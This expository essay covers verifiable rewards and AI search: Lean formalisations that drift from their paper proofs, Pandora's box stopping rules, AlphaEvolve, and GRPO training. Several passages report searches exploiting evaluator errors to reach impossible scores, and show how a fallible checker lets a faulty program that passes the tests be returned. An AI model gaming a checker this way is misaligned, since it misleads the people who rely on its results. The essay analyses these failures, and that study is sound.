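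The Lean proof requires one more derivative of F than the paper's proof because it uses a different calculation. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving for φ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives adds a factor of |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like |k|^(−m−4), so the waves in the derivatives of φ shrink like |k|^(1 + m − m − 4) = |k|^(−3). In two dimensions, such terms have a finite sum whenever the exponent is below −2, so the paper's four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary theorem with an exponent of −4, which requires a fifth.

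The difference in equation (10.19) is more substantial. The equation is part of a proof that two solutions with velocities u and v must be the same, and it bounds the effect of the pressure when they are compared only within a region of size R. The paper's bound depends on B_R, which measures how large v − u is in that region. The bound in the Lean code also depends on A_R, which measures how steeply v − u varies. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean version using the paper's relation between A_R and B_R.

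The methods also differ. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocities. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and needs only a simpler fact about these transforms, which is easy to prove from scratch. That may be why the model used this method, although Bastounis and colleagues don't say so. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

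Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way models produce formal proofs. The model drafts a Lean version of the written proof and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step tests whether the Lean version still follows the written proof, which doesn't appear in f(x,y). If the written proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language doesn't solve the problem, since someone then has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Their result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but specialists can still compare one paper with one body of code.

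The comparison is slow, though. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

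OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence, but it also means that Lean has checked only one of the two proofs. The missing derivative in Lemma 8.6 is probably harmless for the main theorem, because the weaker estimate was enough to complete the Lean proof. The Lean proof doesn't establish the stronger estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use it in other work would have to check the paper's argument by hand.

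The same applies to explanations that people or models write afterward. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce readable accounts from it. Lean has checked the code but not those accounts, which could still contain mistakes.

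## When the checker returns a score instead of a verdict

A theorem prover can stop when Lean accepts its proof, but many tasks have no check that shows when they are finished. One example is the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, a program can confirm that an arrangement of 592 spheres is valid, but that doesn't show whether 593 would fit.

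Achille and Soatto extend their theory to such tasks by replacing the yes-or-no check f(x,y) with a continuous reward R(x,y). If the solver knows the highest achievable reward, it can again use a yes-or-no check by testing whether y reaches that maximum. In eight dimensions, for example, mathematicians have proved that the maximum is 240 spheres, so a solver that finds 240 can stop.

Usually nobody knows the maximum score. There is also no algorithm that can decide in every case whether a score can be improved, because that would include deciding whether any given statement has a proof.

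Even if a higher reward is possible, it may not be worth the computing time needed to reach it. Achille and Soatto measure the user's net gain as R* − λT, where R* is the best reward so far, T is the total computing time and λ is the amount deducted per unit of time. The solver therefore has to decide when to stop.

### Which box to open first

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this kind. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize R. She knows the probabilities of the possible prizes, but has to pay a fee c to open a box. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. For a solver, a box is a line of reasoning, the fee is the compute it takes, and the prize is the score of its answer.

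Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, defined by

E[max(R − z, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average improvement from opening the box when Pandora already holds a prize worth z, and z is the value at which that improvement equals the fee. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) explains that she can calculate each box's z without considering the other boxes. She then opens boxes in descending order of z and stops once her best prize is worth at least as much as the highest remaining z.

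Suppose box A pays 1 with probability 0.1 and costs 0.02 to open, while box B pays 0.6 with probability 0.9 and costs 0.1. Otherwise they pay nothing. For A, 0.1 · (1 − z) = 0.02, so z = 0.8. For B, 0.9 · (0.6 − z) = 0.1, so z is about 0.489. Pandora should open A first because its z is higher, even though the expected net value of opening A alone is 0.08 and that of opening B alone is 0.44.

If A pays 1, she stops. If it pays nothing, she opens B. Her average net gain is 0.08 + 0.9 · 0.44 = 0.476. If she opened B first, she would still open A afterwards, even if B had paid 0.6, and her average would be 0.466. Starting with A is better by 0.01 because one time in ten it saves her B's fee of 0.1.

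*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, describes a later proof by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues that no strategy beats this rule. One way to see this is to imagine that opening boxes is free, but that when Pandora takes a prize, the box's owner keeps any part above z. By the definition of z, the owner receives c on average if she takes every prize above z, and less if she leaves some behind, so these terms are at least as good for her as paying the fees. Under them she can keep at most the largest min(R, z) among the boxes, which in the example averages 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.489, or 0.476. Opening A first achieves this average.

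The rule also agrees with the earlier theory of yes-or-no checks. If a line of reasoning earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then z = 1 − c/p. The line with the lowest ratio of cost to probability therefore has the highest z, and Levin tree search uses the same kind of ratio. Weitzman's rule adds a stopping condition. When c/p is at least 1 for every remaining line, the expected reward from another attempt is no greater than its cost.

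The steps in a line of reasoning also have to be taken in order, since a model can't test its answer after 1,024 tokens without first writing 512. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) gives an optimal procedure when these constraints form a tree. The value of a box has to include the boxes it gives access to. Suppose a first step costs 0.02 and earns nothing, but leads to a second step that costs 0.1 and earns 1 half the time. The two steps together cost 0.12, so 0.5 · (1 − z) = 0.12 and z = 0.76, which puts them after A but ahead of B.

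### The forecast has to be learned

An exact checker can score an answer once the solver has found it, but Weitzman's rule needs the reward probabilities beforehand. Achille and Soatto therefore assume the solver has learned a model that forecasts the reward of each possible continuation. They say that without a forecast, tree search is the best option in the worst case.

A bad forecast only wastes time when the checker returns yes or no, but it can also lead to a worse answer when the checker returns a score. If the solver estimates that A succeeds with probability 0.03 instead of 0.1, it calculates z = 0.33 for A and opens B first. If B scores 0.6, the solver stops, although opening A would still be worth the fee. Every score it received was correct, but the quality of its answer depended on a learned prediction, much as the bird classifier's does.

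The rule is optimal only if the forecasts are right and the boxes are independent. Attempts from the same model often aren't independent. If three proofs by induction have failed, a fourth is probably less likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. Achille and Soatto say that the rule generally remains a strong strategy in such cases.

Deadlines can cause larger losses. If B were available only in the first round, opening A first would earn 0.08 on average, compared with 0.466 for opening B first. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) constructs cases in which Weitzman's rule earns an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best strategy earns.

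### When a score gives no direction

Scores can also guide a search by giving partly correct answers some credit. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) analyses how much this can help. In its score-oracle model, a search algorithm proposes candidate programs and learns about each one only through its score, such as how much of a target sequence it reproduces. Levin search and evolutionary methods both fit this model.

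Each program has fields to fill in, such as which operation to use at each step. In a poor program, a group of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The *coupling width* κ is the size of the largest such group.

For example, suppose a combination lock has six wheels of ten digits, and every wheel starts on a wrong digit. If the lock showed how many digits were right, a thief could solve one wheel at a time and open it in at most 54 tries, and κ would be 1. An ordinary lock shows nothing until all six digits are right, so κ is 6 and the thief may need 9^6, or 531,441, tries.

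Silva proves a general version of this. If each field has d possible values and m of the combinations that change all κ fields improve the score, then in the worst case a search needs at least on the order of (d−1)^κ/m tries. Every score can be the same until the search hits one of those m combinations, so an adversary can always place them among the last candidates the search would try.

He also gives a family of problems in which κ varies while the number of fields stays fixed. The fields are divided into blocks of κ fields each, and the score rises only when a whole block is right. The table applies his formula, 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2, to k = 20 fields with two possible values each.

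| Fields that must be right together | Average number of tries, at best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

A solver can avoid this much searching if it can use information other than the score. In another of Silva's constructions, a search by score takes exponentially many tries, but a solver can work out the whole program from the first number in the target sequence with a few arithmetic operations per field.

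### Exchanging knowledge for search

Reformulating a problem can make the search shorter, but describing the reformulation takes information. Silva's "conservation law" gives the exchange rate. Under certain conditions,

bits of structure + log2(remaining tries) ≥ (log2(d−1)/log2 d) · K(s),

apart from a small correction, where K(s) is the length of the shortest program for the target sequence s. Each bit of structure can at most halve the remaining search.

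The same arithmetic works for the lock. Revealing three digits of a random combination takes about 10 bits and cuts the maximum number of tries from 531,441 to 729, which saves about 9.5 bits of search. The earlier formula for past data gives a similar rate, since data that shortens a solution's code by one bit halves the search time. No re-encoding gets a better rate, provided the conditions of Silva's result hold.

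Those conditions matter because some reformulations seem to break the law. Silva describes a problem in which k switches must all be on. Replacing them with one variable that means "all on" reduces the coupling width from k to 1 and takes only about log k bits to describe, because "all on" is a simple pattern. The law applies only when there is a single solution that takes as many bits to describe as picking one candidate out of the whole search space.

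The conservation law also requires a score that records only whether a program reproduces the entire target, which makes the score a verdict. Silva's lower bound on the number of tries covers graded scores too, but he hasn't proved the law for them. The law therefore applies to searches where partial progress earns no reward, whereas a good score makes the search easier by rewarding partial progress.

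Silva's own search system found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences, but many were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. Most searches either succeeded well before the ten-minute limit or ran out of time, which he says is consistent with an exponential barrier. The pattern is weak evidence for a barrier, because the system tries its methods in a fixed order and some have their own time limits.

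### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, uses a language model to improve programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The system starts with a few simple programs. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each one. The language model then writes variations on some of the better programs, and the cycle repeats.

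AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. Both search for programs that produce an answer, as Levin search does. Many elegant mathematical objects can be described by a short program, while a mediocre one may have no such description.

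Calling a language model is slow compared with scoring a candidate answer, so for most problems the researchers had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for answers. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One call to the language model could then lead to millions of scored candidates.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several. The table gives four improvements and one failure. The proven limit is the best value that mathematicians haven't ruled out.

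| Problem | Goal | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | High | 592 | 593 | 868 |
| How closely a function's convolution with itself can resemble a flat block | High | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 1 |
| Smallest sets whose differences include every number from 1 to n (size squared, divided by n) | Low | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 |
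| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Low | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 |
| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | High | 1.5675 | 1.533 | 1.5675 |

Given the limits, further search could improve the overlap result by less than 0.002, but it could add as many as 275 spheres. AlphaEvolve can't tighten the limits themselves, because it looks for examples and a limit needs a proof about all possible examples.

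The convolution problem shows how hard it is to know when to stop. A quick run by Georgiev and colleagues reached 0.8962. After two other researchers published 0.901564 using gradient-based methods, Georgiev and colleagues resumed their search and reached 0.961 in several more hours. In Pandora's terms, the rival result had raised the forecast for a box they had left closed. They write that they stopped where they did because of their own time and the length of the paper, rather than computing power.

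Expert knowledge also helped a lot. AlphaEvolve couldn't improve the result on sets of differences until the researchers showed it code for a known construction, Singer difference sets. On another problem, it found much better answers after they told it only that a construction of a certain size existed.

More expensive forecasts and samples aren't always worth the money. On one of the easier problems, a cheap language model beat the best published result for a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

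### Designing the evaluator

How the evaluator scores a candidate determines whether the search gets useful feedback. For the kissing number, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and added up how much each pair overlapped. Moving one sphere slightly changes this total, which shows whether the move helped. A pass-or-fail check on the whole arrangement would not show this. In a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on distances likewise worked better than counting how many cylinders touched.

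This agrees with Silva's account of coupling, although his lower bound doesn't strictly apply to AlphaEvolve, because the language model can use the problem, the programs and the user's advice as well as the score.

A smooth score can also be wrong. On the first problem the researchers tried, the search always ended with highly irregular functions that earned impossibly high scores because of errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. For the spheres, rounding errors often kept the total overlap from reaching exactly zero, so the researchers accepted a total below about 10^(−20), then used a mathematical result to show that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby.

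Some answers also have to work in infinitely many cases, which no evaluator can test one by one. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a method to construct such sets over the integers modulo a prime, and scored each method on many large primes. For one three-dimensional construction, another AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

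## Training a model on checked answers

AlphaEvolve's programs improve from cycle to cycle, but the language model that writes them stays the same, so success on one problem doesn't make the model better at the next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model, which should make it need fewer tries on later problems.

### One update, step by step

A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what it does when the checker returns only yes or no. One update has five steps:

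1. For each problem in a batch, sample a group of answers from the current model, often eight.
2. Run the checker on each answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. Compute the group's mean reward and its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. Give each answer a weight, its *advantage*, by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
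5. Adjust the model's parameters so that answers with positive weights become more probable and answers with negative weights less probable.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

In general, if a share p of the answers is correct, the rewards have mean p and variance p(1−p). The weights are therefore

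correct: (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

wrong: −p/√(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p))

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer | Total weight on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success gets a large weight, and so does a lone failure. The total is largest when half the answers are correct.

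GRPO gives every token the weight of its whole answer, so a good step in a failed answer becomes less likely along with the mistake. It also limits how far one update can go. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction. It can also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with its strength set by β.

Mroueh proves that with this penalty, repeated updates lead to a higher success rate than the starting model's, provided the starting rate isn't zero. In his idealised version, where each round finds the best possible policy, the odds of success after each round are the starting model's odds times exp(1/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round. If the model starts at 10% and β is 2, the success rate moves to 37%, then 24%, then settles near 26%. It would settle higher with a weaker penalty.

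In the same idealised version, every correct answer to a problem becomes more probable by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Real training samples only a few answers per problem and reinforces the correct ones among them, so an unusual solution that isn't sampled isn't reinforced.

### When every answer fails

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of answers a zero-advantage group.

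If each answer has probability p of succeeding, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1−p)^8. That is 57% at p = 0.1, 7.7% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. Larger groups don't reduce the average number of answers the model has to write per success, which is 1,000 at p = 0.001.

Raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 is a gain of log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. By the earlier formula for past data, this makes a search 100 times faster. It also raises the share of groups on the problem that contain a success from under 1% to more than half.

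Liu and colleagues describe this as a change in the statistical problem. With a learned reward, the difficulty is estimating what people want from noisy judgements. A proof checker's results need no such estimation, but it may reject every attempt at a hard theorem, so the difficulty is finding rare successes in an enormous space of answers.

### Making successes less rare

The simplest response is to choose problems the model sometimes solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty, with the same number of sampled answers for each. Problems of medium difficulty gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. This fits the table of weights, since groups with both right and wrong answers produce the strongest updates. AlphaProof's practice on easier variants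 of a theorem has a similar purpose.

A developer can also generate problems at adjustable levels of difficulty. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 small environments, each with code that generates puzzles and code that checks answers. In one environment, the code fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from corner to corner with the lowest total. Raising the difficulty makes the grid larger. The researchers kept an environment only if a model's success rate fell as the difficulty rose, which removed puzzles that were always trivial or always impossible.

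They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 16,000 of these puzzles. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although the training data included no problems written for mathematics benchmarks. Training with code-based checkers raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by 14% relative to the original, compared with 4% when the model trained on another model's answers without code or a checker.

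If none of a model's sampled answers is correct, a teacher can provide a correct one. Cai and colleagues measured how many tries a model needed to solve each problem. They picked ten problems that it solved only after 33 to 256 tries and ten that it hadn't solved in 256. They trained the model on worked solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO, and repeated this process for three rounds. The worked solutions give the model information it lacked, and GRPO can build on that information once some of the model's own answers are correct.

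Exploration methods are meant to stop the model from abandoning unusual ideas too early. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO suppresses unlikely uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general to counter this also made irrelevant words more common, and training collapsed even sooner.

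The method discards tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise. It then penalises the model for driving the probabilities of the remaining unlikely tokens towards zero when they occur in a wrong answer. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the method averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points above the best earlier method.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to produce answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

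The trained models scored higher when k, the number of tries per problem, was small. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves the first problem in 10% of tries and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%. But in 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

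Yue and colleagues also found that on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest solved problems and found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six they could judge. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's written responses, but they tested this on only two problems, too few to show that all the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model.

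Whether a model "could already find" an answer depends on k, the number of tries it gets. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries it can find any answer, as Levin search can. Training that raises a success rate from one in a trillion to one in ten still matters in practice, because it greatly reduces the computing time needed to find the answer. Pass@256 can test only whether training has moved problems from well below one success in 256 tries to above that rate.

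Concentrating probability on steps a model can already take can make a solution that was usually out of reach easy to find. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the argument about once in 1,250 tries, and its pass@256 is 18%. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 36% of tries.

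### What the replies found

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems despite a fall in pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 tries before training. Some of these became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

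Some of these changes in which problems get solved are due to luck. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 tries 60% of the time, then may succeed when tested again. A second experiment is therefore more convincing. Chen and colleagues trained only on groups in which all eight answers had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on groups with more successes lowered it. Ordinary GRPO ignores groups in which every answer fails, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which moved probability away from mistakes and towards answers the model hadn't tried.

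They explain the usual decline by noting that a success rate of 1/8 already implies a pass@256 of nearly 1, so further practice on such a problem can't raise it. They overstate this by calling any problem with one success in eight attempts effectively solved. A problem with a true success rate of 0.001 will occasionally produce a success in a group of eight by luck, but its pass@256 is only 23%. Prolonged training was still clearly harmful on two difficult benchmarks, where going from 5 to 20 passes through the data lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6% and raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

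The full method, which gives most of its weight to problems with few successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

Cai and colleagues report a larger effect. Across five models, their curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher's worked solutions could explain much of that gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raises pass@k even at large k. The result is good evidence for combining the two methods, and the drop under ordinary RLVR agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

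### Where the lost solutions go

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could see which ones a model stopped finding. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of the group's mean.

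| Stage of training | Success in one try | At least one success in 256 tries | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training widened the range of problems the model could solve compared with the base model, but narrowed it compared with the model at step 50. The base model produced a properly formatted answer less than 3% of the time, so much of the early improvement may be the model learning how to format its answers.

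The later losses occurred mostly at the first step of a solution. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, for example, a solution might begin by multiplying 4 by something. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of an opening that the trained model rarely used, the model completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the help. The same help had produced a completion rate of only 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

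One would expect this if training reinforces only the answers it samples. An opening that fails early becomes less likely to be sampled, so it has fewer chances to recover. Zhou and Li reversed part of the loss by blending some of the final model's layers with the same layers from step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. Narrowing isn't inevitable. In the OLMo 3 models, which went through two other kinds of training before RLVR, the first calculation stayed about as varied while accuracy rose.

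Attempts to settle the dispute by looking inside models have given mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of training on arithmetic problems. They planted mistakes in its reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, so Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR doesn't change how the model reasons.

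That conclusion is too broad, because a model could learn new strategies without representing arithmetic mistakes any differently. Bangera and Gupta also took their first measurement after 200 training steps, so it couldn't detect anything the model learned before then. They say that pass@256, which rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, proves the model already had the knowledge. But the rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, and a rise is hardly evidence that training added no knowledge.

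*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, by contrast, concludes that RLVR built 13 internal features from scratch, because they had no measurable link with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The features could also have been present in the base model but too weak to measure.

The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that long training with ordinary RLVR makes small and medium-sized open models more likely to give familiar answers and less able to find some rare ones. It doesn't support the stronger claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model, since Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 without a teacher. What a model can learn still depends on its coverage, the probability it already gives to good answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that in many cases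 reinforcement learning needs good coverage to succeed.

### How much of the gain is real

Some reported gains come from the way developers test their models. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that some comparisons give the trained model many tries and the base model only one or a few, so the trained model can look better just because it had more tries. When they retested published models under matched conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. The retested AIME 2024 score for one small model, STILL-3, differed from the published score by 7.87 points, which is more than two problems out of 30.

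Models trained on reasoning also leave fewer questions unanswered. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 blank and R1 left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but less accurate on the extra questions it answered. A test that counts only correct answers doesn't show these added mistakes. Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, since a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 1,136 blanks to 102 after training only to imitate R1's reasoning.

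A third problem is that a model may have seen the test questions in its training data. Tu and colleagues tested for this by showing models parts of benchmark problems. They still consider RLVR effective, but recommend treating contaminated benchmarks as tests of memory. They also advise reporting accuracy for several values of k, giving both models the same number of tries, and tracking how often each declines to answer.

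### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a much broader claim about checkable tasks. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
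- **Speed:** checking a solution takes at most a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei adds that people can make a task more checkable by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. The puzzles of He and colleagues are a good example. Their better results with code-based checkers support the general idea, as do the formal proofs of 2026.

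His main evidence is weaker. He observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would be hard to popularize. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Two tasks can be equally easy to check but very different to train on, so ease of training can't be proportional to ease of checking. Lean checks proofs of all theorems the same way, but GRPO can regularly learn only from a theorem the model proves once in ten tries, not from one it proves once in a thousand. In the path puzzle from He and colleagues, the same code checks easy and hard grids, but the success rate falls as the grids grow.

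Wei's fifth condition partly solves this problem, since a graded score can guide a model before its first complete success. For tasks with a yes-or-no check, he suggests averaging the verdicts on many examples, but that doesn't help when every verdict is "no". For example, a lock with a random 100-digit combination meets the first four conditions, but training on failed combinations would teach a model nothing about the right one.

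Wei could reply that such a lock isn't "possible to solve" in practice. But if every failure counts as an impossible task, no result could refute the law. A fair test would use problems that meet all five conditions and have known solutions, and would fix the training budget in advance. Repeated failures on such problems would count against the law's second claim. If tasks that are harder to check needed a smaller budget, with everything else equal, that would count against the first claim.

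The test also needs a definition of "solved". The kissing number problem in eleven dimensions has an exact, fast check and a useful graded score, but nobody knows whether AlphaEvolve's record arrangement solves it, because a larger one may exist.

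## Searching with a checker that makes mistakes

One of Wei's conditions for an easily trained task is low noise, meaning the checker's verdict closely follows the quality of the solution. How low the noise must be depends on how often the solver's unchecked answers are correct.

### The precision ceiling

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p. A correct answer passes the check with probability T, the true positive rate, and a wrong one passes with probability F, the false positive rate. The solver samples answers until one passes, then returns it.

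A sample can be correct and pass, with probability pT. It can be wrong and pass, with probability (1−p)F. Otherwise it fails the check, and the solver is back where it started, so failures have no effect on which kind of pass comes first. The returned answer is therefore correct with probability

pT / (pT + (1−p)F).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this value the precision ceiling and proves that a solver limited to N samples succeeds with probability

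ceiling · (1 − (1−s)^N),

where s = pT + (1−p)F is the chance that a sample passes. Extra samples make it more likely that the solver returns something, but they don't make the returned answer more reliable.

The table uses a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Precision ceiling | Average number of samples until one passes |
|---|---|---|
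| 0.5 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 99 |

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems. In the last row, a solver with an exact checker would need 10,000 samples on average, while this solver stops after about 99, nearly always with a wrong answer. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is 100 here. For 90% of the accepted answers in the last row to be correct, T/F would have to be about 90,000.

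Iyengar shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most N · F, so with F = 0.01 and five samples the loss is at most 5 percentage points. A developer who tests a system with five samples per problem may therefore not notice the ceiling that will limit its success rate at 5,000 samples.

### What universal search still guarantees

The following result for universal search is inferred from Levin's proof and is not a published theorem. When a fallible check g replaces the exact check f, the search still stops within 4 · 2^l · t steps if some program of length l takes t steps to write an answer and get it past g. This holds because the proof of the time bound doesn't assume that accepted answers are correct. The search returns roughly the accepted answer with the lowest l + log2 t, but the bound doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct.

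The mistakes this causes aren't random, because leaving out a special case often makes a program shorter. Suppose a correct program for sorting customer records takes 60 bits. A faulty one that puts every capital letter before every lowercase one takes 45 bits, and all the names in the forty tests start with a capital. If both programs run equally fast, the search reaches the faulty one about 2^15, or 33,000, times sooner and stops there. Running the search again gives the same faulty program. Adding a test with "de Vries" would rule out that program, and the search would then return the next program it finds that passes.

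Training on past data can only save time when the checker is exact, but when the checker makes mistakes, training can also make the returned answer more likely to be correct. If a hint makes a rare solution 1,000 times more probable, the odds that the returned answer is correct also rise about 1,000-fold, as long as F stays the same. If a model gives correct answers a total probability of 2^(−20), an accepted answer is more likely wrong than right unless T/F exceeds about a million.

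### Weak models with unlimited attempts

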